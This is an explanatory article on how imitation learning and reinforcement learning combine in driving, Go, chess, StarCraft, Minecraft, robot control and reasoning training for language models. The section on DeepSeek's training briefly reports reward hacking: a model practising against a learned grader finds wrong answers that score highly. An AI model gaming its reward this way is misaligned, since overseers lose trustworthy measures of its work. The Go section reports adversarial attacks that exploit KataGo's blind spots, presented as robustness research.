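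*DriveZero* (2026) separates imitation and reinforcement learning most cleanly. It first trains a teacher policy from scratch by reinforcement learning, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Human recordings supply only the scenes and destinations, and the teacher gets exact information about its surroundings instead of camera images. A second policy, which has only cameras, then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. This second policy is the one that could go into a car, and it learns largely by imitating a program that learned by trial and error.

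## Go, chess and StarCraft: human games against self-play

Board games allow a cleaner comparison than driving, because researchers have trained the same network once on human games and once on games it played against itself. The best-known case is Go. Two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every possible game.

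### AlphaGo began by imitating

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started with behaviour cloning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

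A copy of this network then practised against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned only by imitation. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations before each move. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

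AlphaGo also needed a value network to estimate who would win from a position. When Silver and colleagues trained one on human games, it memorised the results of those games and predicted the outcomes of new positions poorly. They solved this by having a network already trained through self-play play 30 million games against itself, then training the value network on one position from each game.

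In matches, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The network trained to imitate human moves was better at suggesting moves to search than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

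### The self-play loop

In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games to train its Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and so played randomly at first. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Training repeats three steps.

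1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates that position's value. The search starts with moves that the network considers likely and shifts towards those that lead to good positions. The share of simulations each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
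2. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide the winner. The result z is +1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the next searches.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

The second part is the behaviour-cloning score with its sign reversed. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates an expert, which is the program itself after 1,600 simulations. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, but the positions after B turn out better, so the search uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The target for B is then 75%, and training raises the network's 10% towards it. The copier at the two levers could not make this change because it had no information about B's reward.

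A search that followed only the moves the network rated highest could still miss good ones. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of each game, they also made the program choose moves with probability proportional to the number of simulations each had received, instead of always playing the one with the most.

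After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it eventually favored some previously unknown variations. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although human players learn these long capturing sequences early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero.

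### Better prediction, weaker play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. They used nearly the same formula, but replaced the search's probabilities with the human player's move. They then tested both networks on professional games.

The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, and the self-trained one predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-trained player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. ChauffeurNet's pure clone showed the same pattern in driving.

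The self-trained network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, although it had never seen a human game. Its average squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale where calling every game even would give 0.25. (Silver and colleagues write the opposite in their main text, but these are the figures in their table.)

The human-trained network had learned from amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how far copying the best professionals would get. AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether starting from human games does lasting harm. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. They did not limit it to a human level, since it beat top professionals 60–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. This fits Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge does badly in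 the long run, but Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the loss.

### How a copy can beat its teachers

In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This suggests that a program that only copies people is constrained by those limits. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of that claim in chess.

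Researchers trained language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The models used no search, received no reward, and were not told the rules. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, which by the usual formula means scoring about 93% against a player rated 1000. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500, which means scoring about 75% against a player rated 1300.

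The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the model picks its moves. At temperature 1, it plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near temperature 0, it always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, because its performance is then the average of theirs. The models outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

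Suppose a position has one good move and ten tempting bad ones. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random, so each bad move gets 6%. A model that imitates these players perfectly learns the same percentages. At temperature 1 it is as unreliable as the players, but near 0 it finds the good move every time. If a game depends on five such positions, a player gets all five right about 1% of the time, while the model at low temperature always does.

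This works because the players' mistakes are independent. The mistakes are spread over many moves, while the correct choices agree on one, so the model in effect takes a vote. The same thing happened with the expert whose hand was unsteady at the levers, except that there was only one teacher.

Now suppose each player falls into the same trap half the time, plays the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks another bad move at random. The model will fall into the trap every time, so it will do worse than any of the players it imitates. Voting also doesn't help when nobody plays the good move, because the model gives that move a probability near zero and lowering the temperature reduces it further.

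The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that slips alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, they found that moves varied less as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

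A copy can also surpass its sources in ways other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If experts share misconceptions, a copy can still surpass each of them, provided they write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. It may also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. Imitation is therefore better understood as limited by what the records contain together, including what follows from combining them, than by the ability of the best contributor.

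### A teacher that grades every move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a model on much richer records. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish some 24 years to compute one at a time.

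A network with 270 million weights learned to predict the grades. To choose a move, it grades all the legal ones and plays the one with the highest grade, without looking ahead. It earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It had some help, because it tended to play indecisively when several moves were winning, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them.

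The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, fairly close to the 99.8% solved by its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With a gap that size, the weaker player would score about 9% of the points on average.

These records are like the notebook in the lever example, but with a payoff written beside every lever, including those nobody pulled. A smaller network trained on the grades solved 83% of puzzles, while one trained only to copy Stockfish's preferred moves solved 66%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position has about 30 legal moves to grade but only one preferred move.

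Stockfish, rather than the network, did the exploring, by searching through continuations that the human players had not chosen. The human games supplied realistic positions to search from. Ruoss and colleagues think that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that grades its moves. The network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero did, scored 2418 in the same tournament without search, although it had the advantage of seeing the whole game so far.

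### StarCraft: strategies too long to find by chance

Self-play from scratch is much harder in StarCraft II, a video game where players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. A ten-minute game takes thousands of actions, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices for each one.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with a policy that has learned to fight with ground troops. To benefit from aircraft, the policy would have to build them in the right order and then use them well, over thousands of steps. A clumsy first attempt makes it lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft before the policy has learned to do this.

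AlphaStar therefore began by learning to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. This version, trained only by imitation, reached an average rating of 3699, better than 84% of players but close to the weakest of those it had copied. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players.

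In smaller experiments, on one map and with less training, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much AlphaStar used human games. The ratings below are on a different scale, on which the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices | 1400 |
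| The same, with strategies taken from human games to follow | 1540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar did worse than the easiest opponent. Using them just as a starting point added only 84 points to the clone's score. Penalizing the policy for departing from the clone during practice added another 380, because imitation then kept guiding exploration towards the variety of strategies that people use. Learning from scratch got almost nowhere with this amount of training, but the experiments don't rule out that it would work with more.

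Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without improving, when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues countered this with a league of opponents, including agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. In the smaller experiments, adding these agents raised the rating from 1540 to 1824.

Starting with an easier version of a game can also make exploration manageable, without human games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random play in a simpler real-time strategy game, where players try to capture a base hidden on a grid. Training on the full-sized game initially failed because a random player rarely finds the enemy base, so they first placed the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

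After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the Generals.io agent was superhuman. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent that cloned expert games, and also got rewards for partial progress, had only reached the top 25. Straka and colleagues note that OpenAI's Dota 2 program also became superhuman without demonstrations, but with hand-designed rewards for partial progress. In both games, people helped the agent achieve its first successes without showing it how to play. Generals.io offers fewer than 5,000 choices per turn, however, so the same method may not work in StarCraft.

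### The ring of stones

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

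Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo then lets it capture the whole ring. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games. Human experts can use the same trick without a computer to consistently beat several superhuman programs, so people can copy what a machine discovered by exploring.

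A program that plays itself learns about the positions that come up in its own games. Rings like these seem to be rare in those games, much as recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car heading off the road. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the updated program could beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against it with a variation on the ring.

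Tseng and colleagues then spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, still won 81% of games. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent of identical strength and habits may do little to make a program explore, but they infer this mainly from ruling out the network design. Too few examples can't be the only cause, because the defenders saw many rings in training and still failed on new variations. Human players find the variations about equally easy to handle.

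### What the games supply

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could accurately simulate the position that would follow any sequence of moves. If games averaged 150 moves, its first three days of training involved more than a trillion simulations.

The rules also gave a definite result without anyone having to judge the play. But Silver and colleagues had to choose a scoring system that works when a game stops early, because the usual human rules leave the score unclear until the players have settled their boundaries. Wang and colleagues found another way to beat KataGo under the same system. Against KataGo without search, their first attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

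The programs could also play a great many games quickly. Somebody playing one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. AlphaStar's developers ran 16,000 matches at once for each of the 12 agents in training, and a lost match used up only computer time. By contrast, a surgeon learning a new operation has no exact model of how the patient will respond, may wait months to find out whether the operation worked, and cannot undo it to try a different cut.

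## Minecraft: learning from videos and practising in a learned simulation

A learner that doesn't have the exact rules of its environment can try to learn a simulator of it, either from its own experience or from recordings of others. Researchers have tried both in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and fight in a randomly generated world of blocks.

The usual test is to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing. The player chops a tree for logs, turns them into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. The player uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace, makes an iron pickaxe and digs for a diamond deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

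Random play in Minecraft almost never completes even the first task, collecting a log. As Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a player already facing a tree still has to hold the attack button for 60 time steps in a row. A policy that presses it at random half the time will do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

### Inferring the keys from the video

The internet has a vast number of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed, so a learner cannot imitate the players directly. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, worked around this in four steps.

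1. They paid contractors to play while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from what the screen showed before and after it.
2. They collected 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept about 70,000, discarding segments with logos or a view of the player's face. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame with a likely action.
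3. They trained a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs).
4. They improved a smaller version of this policy by reinforcement learning in the game.

The first step needs little data because inferring an action is much easier than predicting one. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the screen images in a clip of length T, the two models estimate

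policy: π(a_t | o₁ … o_t)

inverse dynamics model: p(a_t | o₁ … o_T)

The policy has to predict whether a player standing in front of a tree will chop it or walk past. The inverse dynamics model also gets the later images, so it can infer from cracks in the trunk that the player was pressing attack. It correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not seen. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough.

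The cloned policy could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a house, it could make stone tools. Baker and colleagues then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which is one step beyond obtaining a diamond. Training lasted about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or about 22 years of play.

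The results depended heavily on the policy's starting weights. A policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the clone learned to mine iron ore and make a furnace, but not to smelt the iron. The best version started from a clone that had received extra training on videos of the early game. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal reached these milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

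As with AlphaStar, it was important to penalise the policy for departing from the clone during practice. Without the penalty, the policy got no further than making crafting tables. While the policy was learning to chop trees, it probably lost skills from the videos that it had not yet had a chance to use. So the policy needed imitation before it could make progress through practice, but cloning alone never produced a diamond in these experiments.

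### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3, an algorithm from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, needed no recordings of people. It alternates between playing the game and practising in a learned world model (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

The agent plays and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received. The world model learns from these records to compress each screen image into a short code, and to predict the next code and the reward. The policy then practises on these predictions. Starting from a stored moment, it chooses about 16 actions in a row, which is less than a second of play, and a value function estimates the reward that would come later. The improved policy then plays the game and collects new records. If the world model wrongly predicts the results of something the policy has started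 doing, training on the new records can correct it.

After about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one GPU, each of the ten training runs had found at least one diamond. None of the three other reinforcement learning algorithms in the comparison found any. Diamonds were still rare. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reported finding them in 0.4% of games by the end of training.

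DreamerV3 also played an easier version of Minecraft than OpenAI's agent. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu, blocks broke faster, and it received a list of the items it held along with the image. It had no demonstrations, but its designers guided it through the intermediate steps with a reward of +1 for each of twelve items leading up to the diamond.

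Hafner and colleagues used 14 other tasks to test which training signals the world model learned from. Performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, and much less on learning to predict rewards. This suggested that a model could learn a good deal from recordings without rewards, including recordings of someone else acting.

### Practice inside a learned game

Dreamer 4 learned entirely from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of the play that OpenAI had bought from contractors, and used no web videos. The agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and did not play the real game until it was tested.

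1. A world model with two billion weights learned to predict the next image from the previous images and the player's actions. Training such models took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.
2. The recordings also logged events such as mining iron ore. Hafner and colleagues used them to train a clone, which predicts what players do when they are about to complete a given task, and a reward model, which predicts when the task is complete.
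3. The clone then practised inside the world model. Each attempt began from a recorded moment. The policy chose the actions, the world model generated what followed, and the reward model scored it. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function had predicted, and less likely if they turned out worse, with a penalty for departing from the original clone.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the simulation accurate. They trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, because training it on the stretches in which players succeeded would have made its predictions too optimistic. They also withheld the current task from the part that predicts images. If that part received the task of finding iron as an input, it could predict iron because players who look for it often find it, much as the cloned driver relied on the brake light.

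A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the simulation is based on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. It could not simulate a whole search for a diamond, so the policy practised in short stretches, and the value function estimated the rewards that would come after each one.

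Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games. The table shows how often each one obtained three of the items.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clone, without reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Clone built on Gemma 3, a model of images and text | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Clone built on the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
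| The same clone after practice in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of practice, because both agents learned from the same recordings. Practice raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to 13. Only the practised agent found diamonds. It did so in just seven games, but if the two agents were equally good, it would get all seven less than 1% of the time.

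Learning to predict the game helped even without practice. The clone built on the world model made iron pickaxes far more often than the one trained from scratch. Some of the difference may come from more data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the clone trained from scratch used only the parts where players completed a task.

People also worked out the order of the steps for Dreamer 4. During the test, the agent got each task from a fixed list, starting with ten logs and twenty planks. All the clones except OpenAI's had the same help, so it doesn't explain the benefit of practice.

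In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the videos but hid most of the actions. They scored how closely its predictions matched what really happened, on a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, it reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. Another model was trained with actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes. It reached 76% and 80% on the same two measures in two underground and space-like regions, for which its training included only video without actions. These tests measured only prediction, and the agent that found diamonds had the actions for all 2,541 hours.

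### Did Dreamer 4 explore?

Dreamer 4 learned by trial and error inside its world model, without acting in the real game. It tried actions that the recorded players had not taken at that moment, and repeated the ones that led to predicted rewards. This is exploration in one sense, because the policy had to try an action to get its predicted result. But the world model stayed fixed during practice, so the policy could not learn anything from it about Minecraft that the recordings did not contain or imply.

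In the two-lever example, suppose the notebook comes from players who pulled A 90% of the time and B 10%, and wrote down every payoff. A clone of these players earns 0.62 coins per pull. A learner that builds a model of the machine from the notebook and practises on it will settle on B and earn 0.8 coins per pull. Now suppose nobody ever pulled B. The model's prediction for B is then only a guess. If it predicts that B pays 90% of the time when B really pays 40% of the time, the learner will choose B, however many simulated pulls it makes, and earn less than a clone that always pulls A.

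In practice, too, a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy gets into, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models. The survey describes a system called World-VLA-Loop that feeds recordings of the updated policy back into the simulator. This applies DAgger's remedy to the simulator instead of the policy. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), likewise concludes that existing data limit offline learning and that interaction can extend what the data cover. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the clone presumably limits the simulator's failures by keeping practice close to what people did.

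Dreamer 4 is good evidence that a learner can improve on a clone without exploring the real environment itself. It doesn't show that nobody needs to explore, because the contractors had already found the iron and the diamonds, and the recordings showed what happened when they dug in the right and the wrong places. Dreamer 4 also still played far worse than humans.

The three routes to a diamond differ in too many ways for their success rates to rank them.

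| | OpenAI's VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with actions | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
| Practice in the real game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Maximum length of a game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

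Still, VPT and Dreamer 4 used the same controls, and VPT found diamonds almost 30 times as often in games a sixth as long. The most likely reason is that VPT practised in the real game, though it also had far more video. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count the web videos before filtering. The filtered videos that VPT learned to imitate amount to about 28 times Dreamer 4's data.

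### LeCun's argument from video

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who started the company AMI to build world models, thinks a machine can learn most of what it needs to know about the physical world from observation, but not from text. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation. A large language model learns from roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second, so the child has also received about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. More video is also much easier to get than more text. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* summarises a version of his argument in which people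 upload 10¹⁴ bytes of video to YouTube every 30 minutes.

The figures are rough. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version in which the child had received 50 times as much data as the largest language model. That version assumed ten bytes per second for each of two million nerve fibres, or 20 megabytes per second in total, and less text for the language model than the later one.

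A recording's size in bytes is also a poor measure of how much someone can learn from it. A film of a wall takes up more space than a physics textbook. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a model that learns by predicting missing parts needs the parts to be related. That is a reasonable argument for training on video, but it doesn't show how much of the child's 10¹⁴ bytes matters, and children born blind learn to reason without any of this visual data.

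Even if the comparison is right, it is little evidence about whether a learner has to act. During those 16,000 hours, the four-year-old chose where to look, picked things up and dropped them, so the child's visual data already include the results of its own actions. LeCun's definition of a world model, which Brown University (2026) quotes, also includes an action that one imagines taking. Ordinary video shows what happened, but usually not what anybody did to cause it or what would have happened otherwise. Somebody therefore has to supply examples of actions and their results, and LeCun is betting that a few will be enough.

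### A robot arm with 62 hours of data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this on physical robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. The paper comes from Meta, where LeCun, a co-author, then worked. It begins with his aim that machines should learn to act "largely by observation".

Assran and colleagues first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model had to predict a compressed description of those parts instead of the missing pixels, so it didn't have to guess details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze this model and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. The second network learned to predict how the description of the scene changes when the robot's hand moves. The recordings included failures, and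 the researchers used no rewards or labels for success.

To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. If z describes what the camera sees now and z_goal describes the photograph, the program looks for the movement a that

minimises |P(z, a) − z_goal|

where P(z, a) is the predicted description after the movement. It tries 800 random candidates, samples the next batch around the best ones, and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the chosen movement, and the program starts again from the new camera image. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

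The program learned only what the human operators' movements did, not which movements they preferred, so this isn't imitation in the sense of behaviour cloning. The robot also didn't practise the tasks.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings and then further trained by behaviour cloning on the collection that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from.

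| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo and V-JEPA 2 differ in design as well as training data, so comparing them does not show how much the million hours of video contributed. More video was not enough by itself. Cosmos, a video-generating model, learned from 20 million hours of video and then trained on the same robot data, but it failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. It also took four minutes to plan each movement, although it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2.

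V-JEPA 2 needed a fair amount of help. For the picking and placing tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. As plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The experiment therefore supports LeCun's bet for short, simple movements, where 62 hours of other people's actions were enough to make video useful for control.

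### Video models that control robots

Since then, developers have turned more video models into robot controllers. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls these world-action models, to distinguish them from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model trained on images or video with text. *mimic-video* (2025) argues that still images and captions teach a model what things are but little about how they move, so a VLA has to learn physics from expensive robot recordings. A model that has learned from video should need those recordings only to learn control. *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly learns first from videos without recorded actions, then fine-tunes for continuous robot control.

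OpenAI used an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions behind videos of people playing Minecraft. VERA, a 2026 system from MIT CSAIL, applies the same idea to robots. A video model with 14 billion weights generates a video of the task going well, and an inverse dynamics model works out the movements that would produce it. The same video model can control different robots, because only the inverse dynamics model is specific to each body. VERA picked up and placed objects with a robot arm in tasks it had not trained on, and turned a cube with a 16-joint hand.

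Companies are also trying this with robots. 1X says that the world model in its humanoid robot NEO generates a video from an instruction, then derives the robot's movements from the video. The company says this works on new objects and tasks without large-scale pretraining on robot data. Runway, which makes video-generation software, released Praxis-1, a model that anyone can download. It learns from video how objects behave, then needs fine-tuning on data from the robot it will control.

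## Language models: imitating text, then practising on checkable problems

Text is unusually easy to imitate because the words are themselves the writer's actions, whereas a Minecraft video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. Pretraining is behaviour cloning in which whoever wrote a page is the expert. Developers call a model with only this training a base model.

Suppose 90% of the people who complete "17 × 24 =" write 408 and the rest make mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly will write 408 90% of the time. Its training score depends only on how well it predicts the text, so a mistake counts as much as an equally common correct answer. Text does contain some other information about which answers are right, because people also explain multiplication and correct each other's sums.

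But finished writing leaves out much of the work behind it. A published proof, for example, seldom includes the approaches that failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that solutions written by people often omit the steps of reflecting on the work and checking it. A model trained to imitate such solutions therefore gets few examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it, as did systems trained on recordings of careful drivers.

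### Rewarding the answers that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's version has three steps.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
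3. Each answer then gets an advantage A = (r − m) / s, where m is the average of the 16 rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If none is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody marks the individual steps, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward.

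DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from a base model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model received no worked examples at this stage. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Over 10,400 training steps, it learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek had also trained the same base model to imitate selected answers, followed by some reinforcement learning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.2%.

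R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Its answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning to train R1, the model it released.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, but unlike AlphaZero, it started from a base model that had already imitated a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this is why it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to choose between. The web pages in the base model's training data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up its style of reasoning from another AI. To test this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base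 model released before the first public reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard fine-tuned version, so it didn't need another model's reasoning to copy.

The reward has to be hard to cheat. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model that practises against a learned grader for long enough finds wrong answers that the grader scores highly. For creative writing and other tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek relied mostly on imitation and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

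### Why the first success matters

For practice to work, the model has to succeed sometimes at the start. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only about 0.03%.

Training usually allows far fewer attempts per problem than that. R1-Zero went through its problems 1.6 times and wrote 16 answers each time, so it had about 26 attempts at a typical problem. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, it would solve 23% of such problems at least once. If the chance were one in a million, it would solve only 0.003% of them and learn nothing from the rest.

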